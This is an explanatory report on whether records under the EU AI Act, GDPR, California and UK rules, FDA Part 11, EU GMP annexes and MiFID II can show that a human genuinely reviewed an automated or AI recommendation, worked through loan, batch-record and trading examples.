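The international draft sorts the triggers for logging into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The summary accompanying CEN's catalogue entry describes the human oversight triggers as "manual interventions and audits". By that description, the system would write an entry if the employee granted the loan against the recommendation, but perhaps not if she accepted it. This is weak evidence of what the standard will require, because the phrase comes from the summary and not from the draft itself. But the draft has a similar emphasis when it defines control as comparing a system's output with the expected output and taking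 corrective action when they differ, since an employee who agrees with a refusal has nothing to correct.

Other parts of the drafts give more reason to expect a log entry for the employee's click. The international draft's operational triggers include user requests and their outcomes, and a provider could treat pressing "confirm" as a request. The European draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, which includes the click because it changes loan 502 from "awaiting decision" to "refused". But the provider still chooses which events to log, and it may decide that recording the click adds little to an account of how the software functioned.

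According to CEN's draft, an event can also be an expected change that does not happen. This could be useful where a refusal goes out unless someone stops it. If the provider specified that an employee should open each file before the refusal letter is sent, the system could log that nobody opened the file for loan 502. That entry would be direct evidence against claim 3, that the reviewer had the case material open. However, the definition does not require providers to treat opening a file as an expected step.

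The design of the lender's software may matter more than any of these definitions. Article 12 covers logs that the high-risk AI system generates. If the provider's system only calculates a score and sends it to loan software that the lender wrote, the "confirm" button is in the loan software, and pressing it may not be an event in the AI system. The provider could then comply fully with Article 12 even if its log contained no approvals.

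A log that contains only interventions is hard to use as evidence of review. If the system recommends 400 refusals in a month and the log shows six overrides, the other 394 cases have no entry from the employee. She may have read and accepted all of them, or she may have opened only the six files she changed.

### The claims that an Article 12 log can support

For a credit system, Article 12 does not guarantee evidence for any of the five claims. If the provider chooses to log confirmations with user names, the log supports claims 1 and 2 to the same extent as the lender's own "confirm" line. For remote biometric identification, the law requires the log to name the people involved in verification. This gives some support to claim 2, that the named person gave the approval, but the names alone do not show that either person approved the match.

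Article 12 does not clearly require any system to log whether the reviewer had the file open (claim 3), and it requires no entry that would show she examined the case (claim 4). But the log could provide some evidence that her judgment could have changed the outcome (claim 5). If it shows that she overrode a refusal, and the lender's records show that the applicant received the loan, she had the power to change the result in at least that case, though she may still never have looked at loan 502.

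## What organisations using AI must keep

As a deployer, the lender has its own record-keeping duties, mainly under Articles 26 and 27 of the AI Act and under data protection law. Some of these records describe how the lender planned to review refusals, such as a procedure requiring credit officers to open every file. Others concern a particular decision, such as the log entry for loan 502. Most of the paperwork the law requires about human oversight describes planned review, so it cannot show what happened to loan 502.

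The deployer duties cover credit scoring, although McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes an exception for fraud detection. They start on 2 December 2027, as do the provider's duties. The grace period for older systems also covers deployers, so a lender that keeps using an unchanged older system may not have to keep any of these AI Act records. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

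### Records of how the lender plans to review

Article 26(2) requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the paragraph does not require the lender to document any of this. But the lender must cooperate with the authorities, and it would struggle to answer their questions without staff lists, training records and written lending limits. A dated entry showing that the employee could approve loans of up to €20,000 would help support claim 5, that her judgment could have changed the outcome. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time for each file, but Article 26 does not cap a reviewer's caseload.

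A certificate from a general AI course is weaker evidence because it may show little about whether the employee can spot a wrongly counted debt. It might still help the lender comply with Article 4, which separately requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Union amended that article in July 2026 to make clear that organisations need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

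The lender must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment covers how, when and how often the lender will use the system, which groups of people it may affect, and the risks to them. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the lender will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

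An auditor can test the logs against the oversight description. If, according to the description, credit officers open every file before confirming a refusal, a log showing unopened files contradicts it. The lender must also report the results on a standard template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Because the regulator then has a copy, the lender could not easily claim later that its procedure never required anyone to open a file.

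In similar cases the lender may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, so its description may not fit this loan desk well. The lender must update the assessment when anything it describes changes, and an auditor should ask for the version that applied on the day of the refusal. Since the July amendments, the lender may also refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it, so the auditor may need both documents.

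Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a lender that scores applicants will normally need one. The February 2018 version of the EU data protection regulators' guidelines on automated decision-making adds that the controller should record the degree of any human involvement and the stage at which it happens. The lender might write that a credit officer reads the file and may grant the loan, and that this happens after the system produces a score and before the letter goes out. This is more informative than "human in the loop", but the lender can write it before anyone applies, so it doesn't show that an officer reviewed a particular application.

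### Records of particular decisions

Article 26(6) requires the lender to keep the logs that the AI system generates automatically, to the extent that they are under the lender's control. Like providers, the lender must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. If the software company hosts the system and holds the logs, the lender may have nothing to keep, and the provider's matching duty applies instead. Logs on rented cloud servers are probably still under the lender's control if it decides when to delete them.

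The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen points out that logs often contain personal data, which the GDPR does not let firms keep longer than necessary. It reads the six-month minimum as a legal justification for keeping logs at least that long. A lender that wants to keep them longer needs another reason, and the possibility of a legal claim seems a good one.

A bank or other financial institution that is subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation it keeps under that law. It also fulfils the AI Act's general monitoring duty by following those governance rules. Anyone checking a bank should therefore ask for its credit files and internal audit reports, as well as any separate "AI Act log". The financial rules that apply to the bank determine whether it must keep the logs for longer than six months.

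Other deployers must monitor the system as its instructions describe, and report certain risks and serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so a system that refused people because of their ethnicity would probably have caused one. Such a report can show that someone at the lender studied a pattern of refusals, but it is poor evidence that anyone examined loan 502.

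Article 26 requires deployers to document each use of an AI system only when the system does after-the-fact biometric identification, such as comparing a face from last week's security footage with a database. Police who use such a system in a targeted search for a suspect need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review.

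The police must request the authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

The deployer must document each use in the relevant police file and show this record to regulators on request, apart from sensitive operational data. The authorisation is an independent record that someone outside the investigation considered whether to allow the search. It cannot show that anyone checked the match properly, because it may be granted before there is a match. Article 26 also bars police from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, but it does not specify what the file must contain to show compliance.

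### An "approve" button outside the AI system

The lender may handle applications in case-management software, which stores documents and passes each case from one employee to the next. If the "confirm" button is in that software, Article 12 may not cover the employee's click. Article 26(6) may not cover it either, because it applies only to logs that the AI system generates. On this reading, neither Article requires anyone to record the click or to keep a record of it for six months. This is an interpretation, and the Act does not address the point directly.

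The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the EU AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of an AI system, not every software application or automated decision-making system. An AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that moves a file from one desk to another does not obviously do that.

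The opposite reading is also reasonable, because a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If a provider sells the score, the file viewer and the button together as a system for deciding loan applications, it is hard to treat the button as a separate product. The appliedAI Institute describes a similar difficulty with a recruitment platform that has a single overall purpose but combines several AI features, including one from another vendor. However, its example concerns the boundaries between AI features, and an ordinary button is not an AI feature.

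Article 14 provides another argument, because its design requirements for human oversight include a system's human-machine interface tools. A screen where the employee accepts or rejects a recommendation looks like one of these tools, and if it is part of the AI system, Article 12 could cover what happens on it. But Article 14 allows the provider to leave some oversight measures to the deployer, so the argument is weaker if the lender built the screen itself.

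datenschutz notizen takes a more optimistic view of the logs. It says that a bank's logs can show whether reviewers meaningfully assess the AI's recommendations or simply approve them, provided the logs record who reviewed a decision and when. The post does not consider separate case-management software, and a name and a time alone would not show that anyone assessed the recommendation.

The wider reading seems stronger when one company supplies the scoring and the screen as a single product, and the narrower one seems stronger when the lender built the screen itself. The European Commission has promised further guidelines on deployers' obligations, which might clarify the point but would not bind the courts. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft on classification was open for consultation until 23 June.

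The GDPR applies to the record of the employee's click wherever the lender stores it. Article 5(2) requires the lender to demonstrate compliance, so if it says an employee made the decision, it will need evidence from the loan software as well as the AI system. This duty already applies, and the negotiations over Article 22 have not changed it. But Article 5(2) does not specify what form the evidence must take or how long to keep it, so a lender may not learn that it kept too little until someone complains.

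### Six months and a refused applicant

Suppose a German lender falls outside the special rule for financial institutions, uses a system that the Act fully covers, and deletes its logs after six months. An employee confirms the refusal of loan 731 in February 2028.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2028 | The employee confirms the refusal and the letter goes out |
| 14 August 2028 | The six-month minimum ends and the lender deletes the log |
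| 2 October 2028 | The applicant learns that the system may have counted a debt she had repaid, and asks the lender for her data |
| 2 November 2028 | The lender's ordinary deadline for answering under the GDPR, which it can extend to 2 January 2029 if the request is complex |
| 31 December 2031 | The ordinary time limit for a damages claim expires |

Germany's ordinary limitation period is three years, starting at the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned the relevant facts, or would have learned them if not grossly negligent. The applicant could therefore still sue more than three years after the lender deleted the log. Some claims have much shorter time limits, and keeping the log for six months may be enough for those.

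Deleting the log could also hurt the lender's defence. But the applicant may need it earlier, to decide whether a claim is worth the cost. She could argue that six months was too short from the start, because the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose and people can contest credit decisions for years, but winning that argument would not recover the log.

She has better options if she acts before 14 August. Under Article 15 of the GDPR she can ask for a copy of her personal data, and under Article 18 she can ask the lender to keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the CJEU held that people can learn when and why a bank's staff consulted their data, but generally not the employees' names. If the lender's software recorded the dates, they could help her test claim 3, that the reviewer had the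 case material open.

An equality body could also help her. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the lender if necessary. This route also depends on the log still existing.

Under the amending regulation, the AI Office has five years to impose fines on the companies it supervises. A lender that buys its system from an unrelated company would normally answer to a national authority instead, but either authority could investigate long after a deployer has lawfully deleted its logs.

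### California's definition of human involvement

California has two relevant sets of rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for it.

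For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second condition corresponds to claim 4, that the person examined the case, and the third is close to claim 5. A nominal sign-off fails the test even if the employee had full authority. The definition is clearer than GDPR Article 22, but it does not specify what records would prove that the reviewer analysed anything. Under this definition, a business that believes its staff genuinely review each decision may also conclude that the rules on automated decisions do not apply to it, and so never create the records needed to check whether that belief is correct.

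Many loan applications would fall outside these regulations because California's privacy law exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers. Recruitment is a better comparison. The California Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply to systems that make a decision or help a person make one, so an employer cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer.

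Employers must keep their automated-decision system data for four years from the date of the record or of the personnel action, whichever is later. This covers the system's inputs and outputs. If a recruiter followed the system's recommendation and rejected a candidate on 14 February 2028, the employer would have to keep the data until at least 14 February 2032. A candidate generally has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the records should outlast that time limit. The rule probably requires the employer to keep the recommendation and the rejection, but it does not clearly require a record of whether the recruiter opened the application.

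### UK guidance on meaningful human involvement

The UK's new test of "no meaningful human involvement" appears to have taken effect on 5 February 2026, when most of the data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act came into force. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explained what it expects of reviewers in its guidance on AI and data protection, but it wrote that guidance under the old wording. The guidance is therefore only an indication of how the regulator may apply the new test.

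According to the guidance, reviewers must actively check an AI system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They should weigh and interpret it, consider the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Under the guidance, organisations should also record the decisions their AI systems make, whether anyone asked for human intervention or contested a decision, and whether the organisation changed the decision as a result.

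The regulator also says that when reviewers nearly always agree with the system, their decisions may count as solely automated unless the organisation can show that they genuinely assessed the outputs. High agreement alone does not show that decisions were solely automated, since the system may be right most of the time. But a lender whose only record is a column of "confirm" entries would have little evidence of genuine review to give the regulator.

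## Electronic signatures and audit trails under the FDA's Part 11

The lender's "confirm" entry is weak evidence that the named employee gave the approval. For US drug makers, Part 11 of Title 21 (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997) addresses this problem directly by setting the conditions that electronic records and signatures must meet before the FDA will rely on them. A signature that meets those conditions is good evidence of who signed a record and when, but much weaker evidence that the signer examined it.

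### The rules that require the record

Part 11 applies to electronic records that other FDA regulations require and to those that companies submit to the agency under two federal statutes. It does not itself require a company to record how it made a drug or require anyone to check that record. For medicines, the most important of the other regulations are the current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) rules, which set minimum standards for making drugs and are mostly in Part 211.

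A company that makes tablets keeps a batch record of the ingredients staff weighed out, the steps they followed and the test results. Under section 211.192, the company's quality unit, the department that decides whether a batch is fit to sell, must review and approve all production and control records. Section 211.194 requires a second person to review laboratory records "for accuracy, completeness, and compliance with established standards", in the words of FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018).

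Part 211 requires a reviewer to examine the batch record, and Part 11 governs the electronic signature that documents the examination. If the reviewer signs without reading the record, the signature can fully comply with Part 11 even though the review violates Part 211. Anyone assessing the record needs Part 211 to establish what the reviewer had to do and Part 11 to establish what her signature proves.

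### What goes into a signature

Ines Moreau, an invented reviewer in the tablet maker's quality unit, is about to sign the record for batch 17. The company had to verify her identity before giving her an electronic signature (section 11.100). The signature must be unique to her, and the company may never reassign it, even after she leaves. The system must also check that she has permission to sign this kind of record (11.10(g)).

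A signer needs at least two identification components, such as a user name and a password, unless the system recognises her by a physical trait such as a fingerprint (11.200). The company must run the system so that nobody else can use her signature unless at least two people collaborate. But if she has told a colleague her password, he can sign for her, and the record will look the same as if she had signed.

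The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship" (11.50). These details must appear on screen and on any printout. The system must also link the signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another record "by ordinary means" (11.70). Without that link, someone could move a signature from the record for batch 16 to the record for batch 17, so the signature would be weak evidence that the signer had reviewed batch 17.

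Section 11.10(e) also requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail that records operators' entries and the actions that "create, modify, or delete" electronic records. Changes must not obscure previously recorded information. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself, which avoids the problem that six-month logs can cause for a refused loan applicant.

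Buta, in a post for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls 11.10(e) one of the most under-implemented requirements for computer systems in the industry, because many teams log only who changed what and when. Before relying on a trail, an auditor should check that it also keeps the old values.

The rule also requires the audit trail to record events "independently", which seems to mean that the computer writes the entries rather than the operator. Because the company runs the computer, the trail is not an independent record when the FDA is checking the company as a whole. The FDA guidance recommends that system administrators, who may be able to alter files and settings, not be the people responsible for the content of the records.

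### Forty batch records in one session

Moreau logs in at 14:00 with 40 batch records waiting. At 14:02:10 she signs the first with her user name and password. For later signatures in the same continuous session, Part 11 requires only one signature component that nobody else can use, so she types just her password for each of the other 39 records. She signs one every 30 seconds and finishes at 14:21:40. If she had logged out halfway through, she would have needed both her user name and password for the next signature.

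The rule seems to require a password for every signing, but its text leaves unclear whether one signing can cover several records. A company might let a reviewer tick boxes for 40 records and type her password once. This would produce 40 signatures with the same time, which would be hard to tell from 40 separate decisions without looking at how the signing screen worked.

Here is what the system holds for batch 17, and which of the five claims each item supports.

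| Item | Entry for batch 17 | Support for the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail (11.10(e)) | Signature added, 14:10:10 | Claim 1, an approval was recorded |
| Date and time (11.50) | 14:10:10 on the signed record | Claim 1 |
| Link to the record (11.70) | Signature attached to batch record 17 | Claim 1, for this batch in particular |
| Printed name (11.50) | Ines Moreau | Claim 2, the named person gave it |
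| Unique signature (11.100) | Issued only to Moreau | Claim 2 |
| Identification components (11.200) | Password entered | Claim 2 |
| Meaning (11.50) | "Review" | Moreau's own statement of claim 4, that she examined the record |
| Authority check (11.10(g)) | Moreau may sign batch records | Slight support for claim 5, that her judgment could have changed the outcome |

Nothing in the table supports claim 3, that she had the material open. Opening batch record 17 does not create, modify or delete anything, so the audit trail need not capture it. The FDA guidance also includes audit trails that track attempts to access a system. That would cover Moreau's log-in at 14:00, but not clearly her opening of a particular file. Her employer's software may log openings anyway, and an auditor should ask for that log, but Part 11 does not clearly require the company to have it.

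Even if the company has such a log, it may not show who read the records. The guidance allows staff to share an account for viewing data if nobody can use the account to change data or settings. Suppose Moreau spent the morning reading all 40 records through a shared viewing account and then signed them one after another in the afternoon. The log would show that someone had viewed the records but not that it was Moreau, and her signatures would look the same as those of a reviewer who had read nothing. The company would still need her own signature for the review, because the guidance says a shared viewing account does not meet the requirement to attribute actions such as second-person review to a specific individual.

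Section 11.10(f) requires systems to enforce the permitted order of steps "as appropriate". The tablet maker could go further and set its software to refuse a signature until the signer, logged in under her own name, had opened every part of the batch record. Moreau's signature would then support claim 3 as well, provided the software worked as intended. Section 11.10(a) requires companies to validate their systems, which means checking that they work accurately and reliably, so an auditor can ask for the validation documents and see whether anyone tested that restriction.

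The word "review" is Moreau's own statement about what she did, and she may not even have chosen it if the software fills it in at this step. It is still more specific than the lender's "confirm", which could mean that the employee agreed with the refusal, had seen it, or just wanted the letter to go out. Signing with "review" commits Moreau to a claim that is false if she did not review anything, but the system would accept the word whether or not she had read a page.

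The authority check covers her permission to sign but not her power to refuse, so it is less informative than it looks. A record showing that she rejected a batch and that the company then did not sell it would be much better evidence for claim 5.

### Who has to review the audit trail

An audit trail shows what people changed, so someone has to review it. In its guidance, the FDA compares this to reviewing crossings-out on a paper record. It expects the people who review a record under the manufacturing rules to review its audit trail at the same time. For production and control records, the quality unit must therefore review the audit trails before it approves the records. Moreau's "review" of batch 17 should have covered that batch's audit trail too.

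The timing of audit trail reviews also follows the underlying rules. Section 211.188(b) requires a review after each significant step in manufacturing, and section 211.22 requires a review of the data before the company releases a batch, so staff should review the audit trails at those points too. Where the rules set no frequency, the company should choose one by assessing the risk, including how important the data are and how errors might affect the product. The guidance is not binding, although the regulations it cites are.

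An investigator can test whether a laboratory meets this expectation. Suppose the laboratory measures the strength of the tablets in batch 17 by chromatography, which separates the ingredients and shows each as a peak on a graph. The software lets an analyst redraw the baseline under a peak, making the peak look larger or smaller. The first result fails, so the analyst reprocesses the data, and the second result passes. According to the guidance, the audit trail should include the details of the reprocessing, and the documentation should include a justification for it.

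If the trail for batch 17 shows the reprocessing but nobody gave a reason, Moreau should have queried it. Her signature at 14:10:10 without a query suggests that she either didn't look at the trail or looked and let it pass. Either would be evidence against a proper review of that batch and a good reason to look more closely at the other 39. A signature on a clean trail is equally consistent with a careful or a careless review, because the trail contains nothing to catch.

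The investigator should also find out what Moreau had on her screen. According to the guidance, a printout of some laboratory data leaves out part of the original. For instance, a printed graph that omits part of a sample's spectrum may not show a contaminant. A reviewer who works only from such printouts can read every page without examining the full record, and she cannot review the changes made to it.

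Records outside the signing system can also be useful evidence. Under the guidance, an email that authorises the release of a batch is a manufacturing record that the FDA may inspect. If Moreau's manager emailed the warehouse at 13:30 to ship all 40 batches, her signatures half an hour later could hardly have affected the decision.

### Shared log-ins, disabled trails and unread records

Part 11's protections fail first where people share accounts. If four analysts all use the account "LAB1", a result under that name could come from any of them. The FDA guidance states that such a system would not conform to the manufacturing rules, because the log-in doesn't identify a unique individual. Besides undermining claim 2, this leaves an investigator unable to ask the analyst who approved a result what he examined, or to check whether he had the authority to reject it.

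The FDA's warning letters, which formally notify companies of significant violations, document other failures. The US law firm Alston & Bird (2018) reported that the agency had issued a growing number of letters about unreliable data since 2014. The letters described companies that had disabled their audit trails, discarded test results and recorded activities that never took place. Some concerned batch records signed by people who had not performed the review.

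If the audit trail is disabled, an analyst can test a sample until it passes and delete the failures without trace. Even a conscientious reviewer such as Moreau, who examines everything in front of her, then sees one good result and has no reason to object.

The signed but unreviewed batch records are the closest parallel to the lender's problem. An inspector cannot tell from a signature marked "review" whether the signer reviewed the record, and so needs other evidence, such as an admission in an interview, an obvious error in the record, or a building entry log showing that the signer was away that day.

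### FDA's warning letter on AI-generated documents

In 2026 the FDA applied the same duty of review to documents written by an AI system. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, followed a three-day inspection in October 2025 of a small homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its manufacturing obligations.

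The company told the investigators that it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the standard instructions for making each product. The FDA replied that a company that uses AI in this way must review the documents to ensure they are accurate and comply with the rules. It treated the company's failure to review them as a violation of section 211.22(c). The quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before the company released its products.

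The company relied on the AI agent even to tell it what the law required. The investigators found that it had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. The company answered that it had not known the law required this because the AI agent never mentioned it.

The lack of review was easy to prove here because the company admitted how it used the AI, and a competent reviewer would have noticed that a legally required step was missing. The inspector also found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so its problems went beyond one weak reviewer. The letter does not cite Part 11, and none of its findings depend on an electronic signature or an audit trail.

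If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must have "reviewed and cleared" any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA did not specify what record would show this. A signature with the meaning "review" seems the obvious choice, but it would present the next inspector with the same difficulty as Moreau's 40 signatures. An inspector may learn more by checking the documents for mistakes a qualified person should have caught.

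The letter does not ban AI, as an attorney points out in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). In its instructions for any future production, the agency assumes that the company may use AI again.

### Whether a named signature deters nominal sign-off

So far, Part 11 seems good at establishing who signed a record but poor at establishing what the signer did. Its defenders can reply that it works mainly by making people careful before they sign. Section 11.10(j) requires companies to adopt and follow written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures, "in order to deter record and signature falsification". A company must also certify to the FDA that its electronic signatures are the legally binding equivalent of handwritten ones and, if the agency asks, provide further certification or testimony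 about a specific signature.

If batch 17 turns out to be contaminated, investigators will find Moreau's name, a time and the word "review", and she will find it hard to claim that a colleague signed or that she was only acknowledging receipt of the file. The lender's employee could plausibly claim either about her "confirm" entry. Knowing this, Moreau may read the record before she types her password. Typing it might also make her pause, although by the thirtieth record it has probably become a habit.

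If the deterrent works, fewer people sign without a real review, which is valuable to a regulator who wants safe drugs. It helps less when someone has to judge a particular batch record, because the signature looks the same whether or not the signer properly reviewed the record.

It is uncertain how well the signature requirement works. The regulation lists deterrence as a purpose, but that is not evidence that it deters anyone. The letters that Alston & Bird described show that some people signed for reviews they had not done. Those letters cover only cases the FDA caught, so they cannot show how many reviewers read their files properly because their names would be on them.

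Personal responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. If Moreau's manager expects her to review 40 records by half past two, the manager has largely decided how carefully she will read them, though she is the one who signs them. An investigator who finds that an employee signed records without properly reviewing them should ask who set the workload before concluding that the employee was dishonest.

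### The EU's draft Annexes 11 and 22

The EU's counterpart to Part 11 for medicines is Annex 11, the section on computerised systems in its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). EU inspectors and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme between medicines inspectorates, drafted a revision of Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI. The drafts came out on 7 July 2025 and were open for comment until 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025).

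PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* agrees with the FDA on user accounts. Every user should have a personal account, and sharing one violates data integrity unless the account is read-only. A smart card alone is not enough to identify a user if someone else could use it.

The draft goes further than Part 11 when a person acknowledges a critical alarm. Suppose a refrigerator that holds an ingredient gets too warm at 02:10 and an operator acknowledges the alarm at 02:50. The log should contain both times, the operator's user name and role, and a comment on why he acknowledged it. The comment "Door was open, stock moved to refrigerator 2" is some evidence that he went and looked, and a colleague can check whether the stock is there. A comment that only says "OK" is no more evidence of this than the click that acknowledged the alarm.

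Under the draft's sections on alarms, the company should also review the alarm log periodically to check whether authorised users acknowledged alarms in time and took appropriate action. A lender could similarly require employees to give a reason for each refusal they confirm, though an employee can paste the same reason into many files.

The EU's draft Annex 22 would cover machine-learning models whose settings stay fixed in use and that always give the same output for the same input. PharmTech (2026) quotes the draft as saying that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The FDA's letter, by contrast, let the company use AI agents for important documents as long as a qualified person reviewed the results. The EU draft relies less on the reviewer because it would keep the less predictable systems out of critical work.

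That exclusion may be dropped. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that many commenters on the draft wanted risk-based rules instead of a categorical ban. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) scheduled an expert workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 and was still considering the consultation results, according to its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*.

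The timetable is also somewhat flexible. GMP Publishing's *EMA* lists the last quarter of 2026 as the inspectors' target for both Annex 11 and Annex 22. For Annex 22, ECA's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* explains that this is the target for giving the European Commission a final text, with publication to follow. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. According to Paris, Annex 11 was further from completion in April, when the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but had not yet reviewed them in detail.

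The part of draft Annex 22 most relevant to evidence of review covers models that inform a person's decision. According to ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a company should keep records of that process and include the operator's responsibilities in the description of the model's intended use. The company should also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance, as it would for any other manual task. A person may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model.

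Suppose a model flags cracked tablets in photographs and an operator accepts or rejects each flag. A properly signed record of her decisions would satisfy Part 11. Under the draft annex, the company would also have data on her performance over time, which could help show whether she is looking at the photographs. The company would have to measure more than consistency, because an operator who accepts every flag without looking is also consistent.

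## Algorithmic trading records under MiFID II

EU trading records have fields that identify who made a decision, and the entry may be a person or an algorithm, whereas a signature under Part 11 always belongs to a person. None of the other three regimes has such a field. If an investment firm's software recommends buying a share and a trader sends the order, the firm has to work out which of them to name in a report to its regulator. These fields come closer to recording who decided than anything in the lender's log, but the firm has a lot of freedom in choosing what to enter.

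### What counts as algorithmic trading

*Final Notice* (2024), the UK Financial Conduct Authority's decision against the bank Citigroup, repeats MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading. Under that definition, an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it afterwards.

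A trader at a German investment firm might see a message from the firm's software, "Buy 10,000 shares in company Z at up to €20.10", and click "send". MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading does not settle whether that click is more than "limited" human intervention.

On 26 February, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing for national supervisors that addresses when trading counts as algorithmic and touches on the use of AI in such trading (ESMA, 2026). According to the text on the website of the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, trading can be algorithmic even if a human intervenes. It is enough that an algorithm determines any parameter of the order, unless it only routes the order to a trading venue or processes the trade afterwards.

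Keller's order is algorithmic trading because the software set the quantity and price. It would not be algorithmic trading if the software had only indicated that company Z looked cheap, and she had then chosen the quantity and price and placed the order by hand.

On ESMA's reading, an investment firm cannot avoid the rules on algorithmic trading just by having a person click. A firm could object that this reading gives the word "limited" little effect. ESMA's briefing is also non-binding, as the law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

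### The two fields

Investment firms must report their trades in most listed financial instruments to their regulator under MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016) specifies what goes into each report. Two of the fields concern who decided:

- "Investment decision within firm" identifies the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell the instrument (Article 8).
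- "Execution within firm" identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the trade, such as which venue to use or which other firm to send the order to (Article 9).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which covers firms' trading systems, makes a similar distinction between algorithms that choose what to buy or sell and algorithms that execute orders. Keller's trade could have involved either kind, both or neither.

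| Investment decision | Execution | What it would usually mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keller | Keller | She chose the share and how to trade it |
| Keller | Algorithm | She chose the share, and software divided up the order and timed the parts |
| Algorithm | Keller | Software chose the share, and she chose the venue or broker |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | Software did both |

The entry for a person is a country code followed by a national identifier. If there is no national number to use, the firm builds the identifier from the date of birth and the first five letters of each name. If Keller was born on 12 March 1985, her entry would be DE19850312ANNA#KELLE. For algorithms, the firm must give each set of code or trading strategy a unique identifier, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm. An investigator can therefore find every reported trade that the firm attributed to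 Keller or to a particular algorithm.

The fields identifying the person or algorithm that made an investment decision are meant to help supervisors find market abuse, such as manipulating a share price. The European Commission reasoned that whoever makes the decision, whether a person or an algorithm, may be responsible for abuse. A supervisor who knows which it was can question the trader or examine the code. This purpose doesn't require the named person to have reviewed anything.

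Trading venues, such as stock exchanges, keep a second set of records. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2016) requires them to hold details of every order, including orders that never lead to a trade. These records contain the same two fields, along with the exact time the order was placed, changed or cancelled.

The venue's record is independent evidence of when Keller's order arrived, but not of who decided to place it, because the venue relies on the firm for that information.

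Firms must also regularly compare their own trading records with samples that regulators hold, and promptly report any errors. This should catch a mistyped code, but it would not reveal that the firm named Keller for a decision she barely looked at, because its own records would name her too.

### An example from ESMA's guidelines

ESMA (2016) issued guidelines on filling in transaction reports. In Example 28, which the online library Better Regulation reproduces, Investment Firm X buys a financial instrument for a client who gave specific instructions for the trade.

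If the client's instructions determined how to execute the trade, Firm X enters the default value "NORE" in the execution field because nobody at the firm made that decision. Otherwise, it must enter the code of the person or algorithm primarily responsible.

According to another part of the guidelines, in Better Regulation's *Block 4* (2016), a firm fills in the investment decision field when it trades on its own account or when the client has authorised it to choose investments. Here the client chose, so Firm X leaves the field blank unless it was trading on its own account.

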